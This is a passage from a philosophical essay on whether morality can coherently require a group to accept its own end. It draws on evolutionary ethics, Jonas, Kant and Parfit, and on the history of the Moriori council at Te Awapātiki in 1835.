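Years after the fire, one of the humans from the fortress might say that the others are arguing about the wrong thing. People have moral rules, he says, because groups with such rules outlived groups without them. To condemn a group for surviving is therefore to use a life jacket as an anchor. His argument goes like this:

1. Morality evolved because it helped groups survive.
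2. What a thing evolved to do determines its proper use.
3. So morality cannot properly demand that a group let itself come to an end.

Walzer weighs the townspeople's rights against the community's survival and concludes that survival matters more. The man from the fortress thinks no weighing is needed, because he sees a moral demand to die out as a malfunction of morality, much as an allergy is a malfunction of the immune system.

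### Loyal tribes and lifeboats

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that a tribe whose members were loyal, obedient and brave, and always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection". But he saw that the bravest men, who go to the front and die in larger numbers, should leave fewer children than the cowards in their own tribe. He thought that praise, blame and the hope of getting help in return might make up for this.

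A century later, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson made the more radical claim that people function better if they are "deceived by their genes" into believing in an objective morality. One of their examples is incest. Children who grow up in close contact until about the age of six rarely feel attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. This inhibition prevents the harm inbreeding does to children, but most people who obey it know little about heredity and just feel that incest is wrong. Ruse and Wilson think morality in general works like this. In their view, we inherit biases in how we learn, and culture turns them into rules.

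Ruse and Wilson infer that another intelligent species could sincerely regard cannibalism as right, and that one species' ethical code cannot be translated into another's. If so, humans and newcomers could never settle by argument who should have the valley. This goes further than Williams, who denied only that the universe has a point of view. Their inference also seems hasty, because they trace our concern for fairness to reciprocal altruism, the exchange of help for help. Any species whose members depend on exchanging help would face similar pressures, and the newcomers keep their promises.

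Ruse and Wilson reach a different conclusion from the man from the fortress. They say that explaining a feeling doesn't automatically make it an ethical guide, and they expect bigotry to decline once people understand where morality comes from.

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin comes closer in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), which compares a rich nation to a lifeboat that carries 50 people and has room for ten more, with 100 others swimming around it. If the passengers take everybody in, the boat sinks. Hardin would admit nobody, to keep a margin of safety. He tells any passenger who feels guilty to give up his own seat. But Hardin says the swimmer who takes it won't feel guilty, or he wouldn't have climbed in, so the boat will have lost that kind of conscience. *Survival or Community*, a critique based on Paul Tillich's theology, objects that Hardin treats survival as the ultimate value and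 limits morality to one's own tribe.

### A war among 520 agents

Darwin's difficulty about brave men who die young remained. Two economists, Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, offered a solution in the form of a computer simulation. They combined altruism, which means helping members of one's group at a cost to oneself, with parochialism, which means hostility to other groups. Each agent inherits one version of each trait, so there are four types:

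| Type | Pays to help the group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of her group share equally. The group gains, but her own share is less than 0.001, so she ends up about 0.009 worse off than if she had kept her contribution.

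In every generation, each group meets another, and the meeting is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial agents there are. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability Δ, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid damaging fights. The stronger group wins the war with probability ½ + ½Δ, and otherwise there is a draw.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 80% of one group and 50% of the other, so that Δ is 0.3. A hostile meeting then has a 30% chance of becoming a war, which the stronger group has a 65% chance of winning. Fighting kills 14% of the parochial altruists on each side. If the stronger group wins, its members also kill 75% (2.5Δ) of the survivors on the losing side. In groups of 26, the winners then lose about three people and the losers about 20. The winners' children replace the dead.

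Parochial altruism can spread even though, within any one group, a parochial altruist would leave more descendants if she became selfish or tolerant. Groups with many parochial altruists tend to win conflicts with other groups, so most of the children who fill the losers' land have parochially altruistic parents.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a program that starts with 20 groups made up entirely of tolerant non-altruists. Other types appear through mutation, and a quarter of each group migrates every generation. Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are both; 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% are altruists, about 85% are parochial,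 and two thirds are both; three quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of the population each generation. A switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Altruism and hostility each do poorly without the other. Altruists in a peaceful world lose out to neighbours who take the benefits and give nothing, while hostile agents who won't risk their lives miss the gains from trade without gaining anything from their hostility.

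A simulation can show that a process is possible under certain assumptions, but not that it happened. Choi and Bowles say that there is no evidence for the genes they imagine, and that teaching can redirect or even override human parochialism. They tried to keep the assumptions realistic. The group size and migration rate resemble those of hunter-gatherers, and the death rate from war is less than a third of an estimate based on archaeology and ethnography. That estimate is disputable because archaeologists disagree about how common war was before farming. In the simulation, larger groups or more migration make parochial altruists rarer.

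Choi and Bowles wanted to isolate the effect of war, so when they built their simulation they deliberately left out some other ways in which altruism can spread. The simulation never settles into a world of tolerant altruists, but given those omissions, this result can't show that people need enemies in order to be kind to each other.

The model also supports the man from the fortress less than he might hope, because its agents are loyal to small groups that fight other humans, and nothing in it would favour loyalty to the species. Hardin (1982) says in *Discriminating Altruisms* that a species doesn't owe its survival to members acting for its good. They act for themselves, for their descendants, or for groups smaller than the whole population. He thinks loyalty to all humanity couldn't last without outside competition, which only enemies from somewhere like Mars could provide.

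The newcomers may be such enemies, but they arrived too recently to have shaped our morality. So if evolution determines morality's proper use, a clan that saved itself by betraying the rest of humanity to them would be using morality properly. Hardly anyone who wants to defend humanity would accept that.

### From origin to authority

Suppose, though, that morality had evolved to keep the whole species going. Would it follow that morality could never ask the species to stop?

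The evolved function of a trait explains why we have it but doesn't tell us how we should use it. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception aren't misusing it. If evolved function determined proper use, every couple who chose to remain childless would be doing something wrong, and men ought to donate sperm as often as they could.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. Our ancestors presumably learned to count because it helped them keep track of children and wolves, but seven is a prime number whether or not knowing this helps anyone survive. Concern for other people may similarly have spread because it helped groups win wars. Someone who pulls a child out of a river still does it for the child, and would have the same reason to do it if there were never another war.

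The man from the fortress could drop the idea of proper use and say instead that a rule loses its authority when it no longer serves the purpose we keep it for. This is more plausible, and close to Hume's view of property in a shipwreck. But the purpose we keep a rule for may differ from the one that explains its origin, and the purpose we keep the rule against massacres for still applied on the night of the fire.

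Biology can still be useful to ethics. Kaufman (2013), in *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson*, places Wilson among those who hope that evolutionary explanations will improve our understanding of what is moral. These explanations might do so by showing which rules people find easy to live by. Kaufman also complains that Wilson passes too quickly over the atrocities of twentieth-century societies that believed they were governing according to science.

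### Does evolution discredit loyalty too?

The origin of a belief can still be a reason to doubt it, as it was for the man who distrusted his neighbour because of her accent. In a 2006 article, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that moral realists face this problem. Realists, in her sense, believe in moral truths that don't depend on anybody's attitudes. Natural selection has enormously influenced what we value, and Street asks how that influence is related to these truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence for evolution to have led us to the truths. She compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. But there is a simpler explanation of why, for example, we think we should look after our children. Creatures who felt this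 way left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true.

Ruse and Wilson had used a similar argument to conclude that there are no objective moral truths. They said evolution makes such truths redundant, because we would think about right and wrong as we do even if there were none. Their argument shows at most that our moral feelings are poor evidence for objective truths, which could exist anyway. Epoché Magazine's *Can Evolution Debunk Our Moral Beliefs* goes further and denies that the facts of evolution have any interesting implications for metaethics.

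David Enoch, a moral realist, replies to Street that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, evolution would have pushed us towards true moral beliefs by pushing us towards beliefs that helped us survive. Street objects that this assumes that one of the beliefs in question is true. The objection matters even more in a dispute about group survival, because anyone who starts by assuming that survival is good has already taken a side.

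Street still thinks that some things matter. In her view, value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, so what a person has reason to do follows from what she already cares about. This resembles Williams's view of reasons, and it gives group survival no special status. If a woman in the fortress thought it through and found that she cared more about not burning families in their beds than about the future of her species, she wouldn't be making a mistake under Street's theory.

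If evolutionary origins discredit moral beliefs, they also discredit the belief that we should put our own group first. Loyalty may be the clearest case. Choi and Bowles describe how hostility to outsiders could have spread because it won territory, whether or not the outsiders deserved it. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that impartial concern for everyone is less open to this doubt, because evolution is unlikely to have favoured helping strangers as much as one's own children. Guy Kahane replies that impartialists still have to say what is good or bad for people, and that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains loyalty. I think he's right that it is hard to limit this doubt to some moral beliefs. If the man from the fortress uses it to reject the rule protecting the town, he can't exempt his own conviction that humanity must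 go on.

### Thinking past the tribe

The philosopher Allen Buchanan offers a more hopeful account, first in a book with Russell Powell and then in *Our Moral Fate* (2020). He accepts that human morality developed among small groups that often had reason to fear each other, but he thinks we inherited a flexible capacity rather than a permanent tribalism. People tend to become exclusive and suspicious where food is scarce, disease is common and strangers are dangerous, and they can become much more inclusive where life is safer and institutions let them cooperate with outsiders.

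Buchanan points to the last three centuries, when many people came to believe that all humans have the same basic moral status and that animals matter for their own sake. They abolished legal slavery and passed laws against cruelty. These changes took a few generations, which is too fast for genetic evolution, and they were not always good for the groups that made them. Buchanan gives much of the credit to our ability to examine our moral rules, notice that they are inconsistent, and change them. For example, if a man says it is wrong to enslave his own people because they suffer and have plans, we can ask him whether the same is true of other people.

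Darwin similarly wrote that once people had extended their sympathy to everyone in their nation, only an artificial barrier could stop them from extending it to people of all nations and races.

A critic could say that only secure societies can sustain inclusive morality, and Buchanan largely agrees. His theory predicts that people who feel threatened will fall back into tribal thinking, and he warns that politicians can set this off by inventing a threat. So humans would probably think least generously about the newcomers when they most needed to judge them fairly. But this doesn't show that people reason better when frightened, and most of us believe that we reason worse.

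Buchanan's argument undermines the claim that morality can't reach beyond the group, but it doesn't show that morality ever requires a group to give up its existence. People who abolished slavery, for example, extended to others a protection they kept for themselves.

### The groups that give way

Hardin's remark about the guilty passenger suggests a different argument, that the principle of giving way refutes itself. Groups that are willing to give way lose their land to groups that aren't, so in time nobody will be left who believes in the principle.

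Hardin supports this with a thought experiment in which God creates a species of pure altruists. Sooner or later a mutation produces a selfish animal, which benefits from everyone else's generosity and offers none. It leaves more descendants than the altruists do, and after enough generations few of them remain.

The idea that morality is a tool for group survival may be good biology, but it's about which traits spread. If a mayor jails anyone who says the town's well is poisoned, people will soon stop saying it, but the water will be as dangerous as before. A principle can likewise be true even if it loses all its followers, or false even if it makes them rich and numerous.

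The principle might not even disappear. Monks don't have children, but Christian monasteries have existed for some seventeen centuries because each generation recruits the next from outside. Hardin himself points out that people can share ideas without losing them. Outsiders still admire the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who kept to their law against killing when invaders came. A swimmer pulled into a lifeboat may learn generosity from being rescued, although Hardin assumes he won't.

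The argument also casts doubt on the intuition it is supposed to support. If groups that gave way disappeared, then nearly everyone alive descends from people who refused to. We would therefore feel sure that a group should never give way even if that were false, so our confidence is poor evidence that it is true.

Still, Hardin's point is serious for some of the people he criticises. A principle defeats itself if following it frustrates its aim. Someone may give up her seat in the boat because she wants a gentler world. If a bully takes it, she has made the world a little less gentle, and if every gentle person does the same, only bullies will be left. Anyone who cares what future people will be like has a reason not to yield to the ruthless.

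That reason depends on who takes the seat. The fighters who marched on the fortress meant to kill everyone in it, and a world left to them would probably be crueller. The newcomers in the original story keep their promises and bear no one malice. If humans gave way to them, the world might have at least as much kindness as before, and Hardin's remark about conscience would then give humans no reason to stay.

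## Is an argument for giving up group survival coherent?

Suppose that one of the thousand humans in the fortress, Marta, had tried to stop the others from burning the town. She argued like this:

1. If we burn the town, we will kill ten thousand people who have done nothing to us.
2. Nobody may do that, even to save humanity.
3. So we must leave the town alone, although humanity will then end in the morning.

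Many people would answer that humans may do even that to save humanity. Others would say that a human who argues for letting humanity end contradicts herself, so nobody needs to consider her argument.

An argument is coherent, in a narrow sense, if its conclusion contradicts neither its premises nor the conditions for offering it. Arguing aloud that nobody can speak is incoherent, because nobody could offer that argument aloud if its conclusion were true. Coherence is a low standard, and even a terrible argument can meet it: "Species that wear hats ought to die out, and humans wear hats, so humans ought to die out."

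Marta's argument seems to meet this standard. She has to be alive and have a listener while she makes it, but neither has to be true the next day, just as a dying woman can dictate a will. Anyone who calls Marta incoherent must therefore find a less obvious contradiction. Where a rule came from doesn't determine what it can require, so it isn't enough to argue that morality can't require groups to give up survival because it evolved to keep them alive. Four other charges of incoherence don't depend on evolution.

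### Aiming, accepting and refusing

People can give up their group's survival in three ways, and the charges don't affect them all equally.

- They can *aim* at the group's end. Suppose humans decide that the world would be better without them and agree to have no more children.
- They can *accept* it as a side effect. Suppose humans carry a disease that doesn't hurt them but is killing millions of newcomers, and the only treatment that clears it from human bodies also makes people sterile. If everyone takes the treatment, they mean to stop the disease, and they know that humanity will end with them.
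- They can *refuse* to do wrong to prevent it, as Marta does.

We can tell these apart by asking how people would react if humanity unexpectedly survived. Those who aimed at its end would have failed. Those who took the treatment would be delighted if some of them had children after all. Marta would also be delighted if snow blocked the pass and the faction went home.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to medieval theology, we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it, provided the good we are pursuing is important enough. Critics reply that the harm is just as great either way. Whoever is right, the three positions need different premises. A person who aims at humanity's end must think it would be good, or would lead to something good. A person who takes the treatment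 must think stopping the disease matters more than humanity's future. Marta can think humanity is the most precious thing in the universe, as long as she also thinks there are things people may not do to save it.

Her view is also strict about who does the killing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes wanting there to be less coercion in the world from wanting not to coerce anyone oneself. The second aim is agent-relative, and a person who has it will not coerce anyone even to prevent more coercion by others. Suppose the town held only five hundred people. Burning it would then kill fewer innocent people than letting the faction kill the thousand humans, and someone who simply wanted less killing might burn it. If Marta's aim is that she and her companions murder nobody, the smaller number needn't change her mind.

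### Human reasons against humanity

Williams held that the universe has no point of view, and that human values are ours. A careless reader could turn this into a charge against Marta:

1. All our reasons come from a human point of view.
2. A reason that comes from a point of view cannot count against the survival of those who share it.
3. So no reason of ours can count against the survival of humanity.

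Williams would accept that our reasons come from a human point of view, but nothing he says implies the rest. Grau explains that, for Williams, it's unsurprising that ethics is largely about us, since it comes from us, but the connection isn't necessary. Where a value comes from doesn't determine what it is about. Similarly, a woman can say in Welsh that her children would be better off speaking English, and a referee can award a penalty against his home town under rules the town invented. Williams himself relies on this distinction when he calls concern for animals a human disposition, since the concern comes from humans but is about animals.

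People don't usually think that concern for animals requires them to die for animals, but this shows only that most people give that concern limited weight. If a human concern can count against eating meat, the fact that it is human doesn't explain why it could never count against a larger human interest. A mother's love for her son is part of her own point of view, and it may lead her to die for him.

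A reason for preserving humanity can also be a reason for letting it end. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, describe a dispute between two philosophers, Kraut and Murphy. Kraut presumes that we should perpetuate humanity indefinitely because future people would enjoy such great benefits. Murphy objects that this reasoning might favour the end of human life if non-human descendants could enjoy greater benefits. Kraut could reply that only human goods count. But Murphy can start from things that humans value and reach a conclusion that is bad for humanity without contradicting himself.

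The charge does restrict Marta's argument if Williams is right about the universe. He calls it "a total illusion" to think that credentials from outside human life could justify some of our concerns and condemn others. So she can't tell the others that the universe is on the town's side. She has to appeal to something that at least some of them already care about.

### Jonas and the survival of responsibility

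The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made the existence of future humans an ethical question. Older rules, such as "Love thy neighbour as thyself", concerned people alive at the same time and presupposed that there would always be people. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) asks whether prudence is our only reason not to saw off the branch we sit on. He answers that the "we" who may fall is all future mankind, and that the survival of the species is "more than a prudential duty of its present members".

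He gave this duty a foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in 1979. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, quote his claim that the first thing we are responsible for is "the possibility of there being responsibility in the world". Jonas thought that this possibility depends on the existence of humans. His view suggests a second charge against Marta:

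1. There can be obligations only while there are beings who can bear them.
2. Obligation requires us to preserve whatever makes obligation possible.
3. Only humans can bear obligations.
4. So no obligation can require humans to let humanity end.

Obligations need somebody to bear them, but it's less clear that we must therefore keep such beings in existence. In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, Tiarsmith (2013) finds Jonas's argument for this untenable but defends his conclusion. Tiarsmith argues that we can't hold an ethical principle supreme and also be neutral about whether it continues to exist, so any principle that binds us must include a duty to preserve its own preconditions.

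Many duties don't work like this. Doctors have a duty to treat the sick, which depends on people being ill, but they have no duty to keep people ill. We ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make new ones just to have some to keep. "Whoever is alive must not murder" could also be a supreme principle, and it would not be broken if nobody were alive.

A follower of Jonas could reply that responsibility is different from any particular duty. If it disappeared, nothing would be left in the world that anyone ought to do, and this would be a terrible loss. That may well be true, but it is a claim about value, and Marta can accept it and still think that preventing the loss does not justify murdering ten thousand people. She would contradict herself only if she also believed that preserving responsibility outweighs everything else.

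Tiarsmith also argues that if we owe something to future people only if they will exist, then we wrong them by leaving them a depleted world, but can avoid wronging them by depleting it so badly that they are never born. This result is uncomfortable and is a good reason to think that extinction matters in its own right, but it isn't a contradiction. Similarly, a man who doesn't turn up to help you move house has wronged you only if he promised to help. Marta also isn't trying to escape a duty to her descendants by making sure she has none.

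The charge is weaker still if the rivals are moral agents too, as the newcomers seem to be, because responsibility would then continue without us. Jonas might answer that what matters is the "idea of Man", which he said "demands the presence of its embodiment in the world". But if this is the idea of a being who can take responsibility, the newcomers embody it as well as we do. If only *Homo sapiens* can embody it, the importance of responsibility no longer explains why humans must survive. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur had a related doubt. He thought biology could show that life is interested in its own continuation, but that Jonas's imperative requires future beings to live up to an idea of humankind, which needs a different foundation.

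Machines are a harder case. Lavazza and Vilaça think we should preserve humanity, but that if we can't, sentient or rational artificial successors could carry on some of its value. Jonas held that only organisms are individuals in any serious sense. An organism must keep renewing itself with new matter or it stops existing. Someone who shared this view might doubt that a machine with nothing at stake could be responsible for anything, however well it followed rules. On that view, humans might have a duty not to leave the world to such machines, but that duty wouldn't stop them from leaving it to living newcomers.

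Jonas also asked whether we may be inhumane so that humans can continue to live on the Earth, and Tiarsmith devotes a final chapter to this question. Jonas's first duty is that there should be people, but he puts equal stress on their being able to be "truly human". He could perhaps excuse the humans who burned the town, because they might still be capable of remorse and of living better afterwards, but he can't say that it makes no difference how humanity survives.

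### If every group gave way

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. This suggests a third charge:

1. A moral principle must be one that everybody could follow.
2. If every group gave up its existence, no group would be left to follow the principle.
3. So no moral principle can tell a group to give up its existence.

The charge has some force against a rule like "always make way for the other group", because such a rule can fail when both groups follow it. If humans and newcomers both made way in the dry valley, each would leave the only spring to the other, and everyone would die of thirst.

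Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that the aims it gives each person will be worse achieved when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. The rule about making way fits this definition if it tells each group to help the other survive. Parfit thinks the best moral theory can't have this defect. Fullhart (2023) disagrees in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, and argues that such a theory can still be consistent and tell people what to do.

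Marta doesn't have to take a side, because she holds only the narrower principle that a group should yield if the alternative is a grave wrong. If every group followed it, the faction would never have marched on the fortress, since exterminating the humans would be a grave wrong. There would be no murderers for any group to yield to. Bad luck could still leave two settlements with enough water for only one, but neither would massacre the other for it. They could draw lots, and the losers would have to accept the result. Such a world is possible, and though some groups might die out in it, fewer would than do now.

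In practice, people who don't follow the principle may kill those who do, which is a serious drawback. But under Kant's test, we judge a principle by what would happen if everybody followed it, so the principle doesn't fail just because others break it.

A more practical objection is that a group known to follow Marta's principle may invite the crimes the principle condemns. If the faction knows that the humans would rather die than burn the town, it can march without worrying about its families. If it were less sure, it might stay at home.

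Parfit calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well by trying to achieve them. He imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. A stranger could drive him home, and he promises her a large reward when they get there. But he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. She can tell that he won't pay once he is home, so she leaves him in the desert. Even in purely selfish terms, he would have done better if he had been someone who keeps promises.

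Parfit doesn't conclude that the theory that each person should do what is best for himself is false. On that theory, the selfish driver should become trustworthy if he can, because this would be better for him. A principle against grave wrongs could likewise imply that humans should build stronger walls or keep quiet about their scruples. If Marta's aim is only that her own side murder nobody, she achieves it even if the faction attacks. But anyone who wants fewer murders on every side should take the objection seriously.

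It might even be useful for humans to believe that they may do anything to survive, since this would frighten off attackers. An example from Parfit shows why its usefulness wouldn't make the belief true. Suppose that people can read your mind, and you convince yourself that it is rational to ignore threats even when ignoring them would be disastrous. Most people will then stop threatening you, so the belief is good for you. But then somebody threatens to blow you both up, you ignore him, and he does it. Ignoring him was irrational, even though it had been useful to believe it was rational.

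Parfit also distinguishes self-defeating theories from self-effacing ones, which imply that people should believe some other theory. In his view, a self-effacing theory can still be the best one, just as a principle can be true when no one believes it any longer.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against Parfit's defence of indirectly self-defeating theories, and Fullhart leaves the matter open because a theory can be indirectly self-defeating in several ways. Even if such theories are defective, a critic would still have to show that Marta's principle is one of them, since most groups can refuse to commit massacres without tempting anyone to exterminate them.

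### Could anyone be moved by it?

Williams's own theory of reasons supplies the last charge:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motivations she already has.
2. No human could deliberate soundly from her motivations to accepting the end of humanity.
3. So no human has a reason to accept it.

Even if Williams is right about reasons, it's hard to believe that *no* human could reach this conclusion. Grau points out that deliberation, as Williams understands it, does more than find the means to fixed ends. People can use their imagination and may change their ends when they see what the means involve.

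Suppose a man in the fortress wants humanity to survive and has already picked up a torch. Sympathy, shame and an ideal he already holds could each lead him to put it down. He might picture the families asleep in the town and feel sorry for them. He might imagine explaining to his grandchildren how they came to be born, and feel ashamed. Or he might remember that he has always admired people who protect children, and find that he would rather die than fail to be one of them.

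Loyalty could do the same. A family that has run a bakery for five generations may close it rather than stay in business by selling bread that makes people ill, and pride in the family name may be one of their reasons. Someone loyal to humanity may likewise care what humans are like as well as whether they survive. Singer seems to be another counterexample, since he says he would accept the verdict of Williams's wise visitors if they were right.

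But some people may feel nothing for the newcomers, have no ideal that forbids the massacre, and be unable to acquire either by thinking clearly. On Williams's theory, Marta's argument gives them no reason to stop. She can call them cruel and try to take their torches away, but she can't truthfully say that they have overlooked a reason. A believer in external reasons would disagree, but either way her argument is coherent, because an argument can be coherent without giving everyone a reason to act on it.

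The charge is more troubling for somebody who *aims* at humanity's end. Most people could find in themselves some reason to oppose burning families in their beds, but far fewer could find any that would lead them to want a world without humans. An argument for such a world therefore has to begin with a concern they already have, such as a horror of suffering.

### One life and a whole people

A woman on a sinking ship gives her place in the lifeboat to a stranger and drowns. People may think her saintly or foolish, but nobody thinks she contradicted herself. Yet one could bring the same four charges against her as against Marta's argument. Her reasons came from her own point of view but counted against her survival. She had to be alive to have any duties, and they ended when she died. If everyone gave up every seat, the boat would leave empty. She also had strong motives to live. None of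 this makes her choice incoherent, so the four charges alone don't show that Marta's argument is incoherent. Tiarsmith suggests that giving up something as basic as food can even be a powerful affirmation of human life, as in Gandhi's hunger strikes.

When the woman drowns, her friends can remember her and finish what she started, but if the last humans die, no humans will be left to do this for them. The newcomers might read our books, but nobody would remember what it was like to share our jokes. This makes the loss much greater, which is a reason to demand a better argument for accepting it.

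The woman also gave up only her own life. Some of the people in the fortress are children, and some of the adults would rather burn the town. If the others killed them in order to end humanity, that would be murder, however large the majority in favour. In the disease case, each adult can agree to the treatment for herself, but forcing it on those who refuse would need a further argument.

Consent matters much less when people only refuse to do wrong. The father who won't kill another child to get his daughter a kidney hasn't sacrificed her, because she never had a right to that kidney. The children in the fortress have a right to the adults' protection, but that right doesn't extend to having the adults murder other children for them.

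A group also has no single will to decide with. Most people think each of us may choose to have no children, and Tiarsmith cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who says any moral theory must accommodate this. But Tiarsmith denies that the whole species may stop having children, and worries about how to reconcile the two views.

Fullhart's discussion of self-defeat suggests an answer. In one of his examples, two surgeons can save a patient only if both come to the hospital, and it would be cruel for just one to turn up. Each knows the other will stay at home with a sick child, so each should stay at home too. But if we ask what the two should do together, they should both operate. These answers are consistent because they are about different options. Neither surgeon can choose what the other does, but together they could save the patient. Similarly, a woman who decides against having children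 can rely on billions of other people to have them. But if we ask what all humans should do together, there is no one else to rely on.

So we can't show that a group may let itself end just by pointing out that each member may give up her own life, or her chance of having children. Anyone who wants the group to *aim* at its end has to justify what the members would be doing together. Marta has an easier task, because the town will burn only if somebody sets fire to it. If she can convince each person in the fortress not to, humanity will give up its survival without anyone deciding that it should end.

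## What arguments for giving up survival have been made, and do they succeed?

An argument like Marta's reportedly won a real debate in about 1835 on the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The islands are the home of the Moriori, a Polynesian people. According to their traditions, an early war between clans ended when an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua forced himself between the two sides and forbade killing for ever. RNZ's *Moriori*, an episode of a New Zealand history series, describes how later generations preserved this law. Fathers took their sons to an altar where the old weapons lay, explained what they were for, and had the boys put them back. Men who quarrelled fought with long staffs and stopped at first blood.

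### The council at Te Awapātiki

In November and December 1835 a British ship landed about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Tama and Ngāti Mutunga. Years of musket warfare had driven them from their homeland. Te Tari Whakatau's *Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri*, a government summary of one tribe's historical claims, says they came "in search of security". The historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* says they expected little resistance. Many arrived sick, and the Moriori fed and nursed them. Within a month or so, armed parties were walking through Moriori districts, telling people their land now belonged to the invaders and killing those who resisted.

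Nearly a thousand Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, a sacred place on the coast, and debated for three days. The young men wanted a combined attack. They outnumbered the invaders two to one and expected to win, even if many of them died. They admitted that Nunuku's law forbade killing but argued that this was a special case. The elders, led by Torea and Tapata, answered that the law had no exceptions. Denise Davis and Māui Solomon report in the encyclopedia Te Ara that the elders saw it as a covenant with their gods. The elders prevailed, and the council decided to go home and offer to share the land.

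The Moriori never got to make the offer. Two Ngāti Tama chiefs had reportedly come across the council while scouting and left before it ended. RNZ suggests that the chiefs heard the talk of an attack but not the decision against it, and that the invaders therefore struck first, as the Moriori returned to their villages. If so, the invaders acted out of fear of an attack that the Moriori had already decided not to make.

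The invaders killed about 300 people, by Māori accounts, and enslaved the rest. They separated families and forbade Moriori to marry each other. In 1862 the surviving elders petitioned the governor for their land and freedom, and listed 1,663 people who were alive when the invaders landed. According to *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018), the list records 226 men and women whom the invaders killed, 1,336 who died later and 101 who were still living. Many of the later deaths came from ill-treatment or from what Moriori called *kongenge*, a deep despair. Davis and Solomon add that European diseases killed many. By 1901 only 31 Moriori lived on the islands. The historian André Brett, whom RNZ quotes, considers this a genocide by the standard definition, partly because the invaders prevented births. In *Rēkohu and histories of violence* he warns against using these events to denigrate anyone today.

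The Moriori did not die out, although generations of New Zealand schoolchildren were taught that they had. In the 2013 census, 738 people named Moriori as their tribe.

These figures are less exact than they look. The elders compiled their list 27 years after the invasion and could not recall the names of many children. Their scribe, Hirawanu Tapu, had been about 11 at the time, and the surviving version of the young men's speech comes from him. Torea, who had argued the other side, also signed the petition. Accounts of the invasion itself rely heavily on Alexander Shand, an islander who says in *The Migration Of Ngatiawa To Port Nicholson* that he had his account from Māori, many of whom had taken part. Even the date is uncertain. Solomon (2019), in *Moriori*, puts the meeting in early 1836 and describes a decision not to *retaliate*, which differs from a decision not to resist. Ngāti Mutunga's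 descendants on the islands have also questioned the official history. A parliamentary committee replied, in its report on the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, that the history accurately summarises facts agreed between Moriori and the Crown, but that agreement did not include Ngāti Mutunga. Still, nobody seriously doubts that the population collapsed, and the accounts agree that the elders held to the law.

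### Was the council right?

The elders' position was stricter than Marta's. The people in her town had attacked nobody, whereas the invaders were liable to defensive force, as was the man who came at Nora with a knife. Anyone who believes in self-defence will therefore reject the elders' law as a rule for everybody. But the elders could defend it without claiming that it binds everybody. They could say that the Moriori had vowed never to kill, and that such a vow is worth little if it lapses the first time someone gives you a reason to break it.

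It is also doubtful that Moriori meant to give up their survival. They refused to kill, but they hoped to live alongside the invaders. In one sense the refusal even protected the group, because under Moriori law a killer became an outcast with no right to land, and a victorious army would have lost its place in the community. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, Moriori later took pride in having killed no Māori, though one enslaved man, Koche, is said to have tried to poison his master. Solomon, who is descended from Torea, says it took courage to stand by the law despite such provocation.

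Each man at the council could give up his own right to fight back, but it is harder to say whether the elders could give up that right for others. Solomon writes that they *forbade* the young men to fight. Davis and Solomon describe the council as a meeting of men, though women were nearly half of the adults on the list of those killed. Marta's companions could tell their children that no child has a right to have other children burned for her, but the elders had no such argument, because killing the invaders would not have been murder. On most views, their daughters were entitled to the defence that the elders asked them to do without.

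Immanuel Kant is sometimes quoted in support of decisions like this one. In a passage that Harper's reprinted in *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (2007), he asks what value human life on earth would still have if justice were gone. He was writing about criminal law and arguing against the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish. He also imagines the people of an island who agree to disband and scatter across the world, and says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. So Kant did not object to a people ending itself by agreement, as long as it carried out justice first.

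Kant's principle supports Marta's position, because burning the town would sacrifice innocent people to save a group. It gives the elders little support, since he allowed states to fight when attacked. The principle is also exaggerated. A girl born in the fortress ten years after the fire might be kind and happy, and it would be absurd to tell her that her life has no value because of what her grandparents did.

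### Sparing people from existence

Some philosophers have discussed arguments that the world would be better without a particular group, which the Moriori elders never claimed about their own people. The inventor of the first such argument meant it as a joke to mock a theory.

Karl Popper had suggested in the 1940s that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In a short paper of 1958, R. N. Smart asked what would follow if this were the whole of morality, a view he called negative utilitarianism:

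1. We ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
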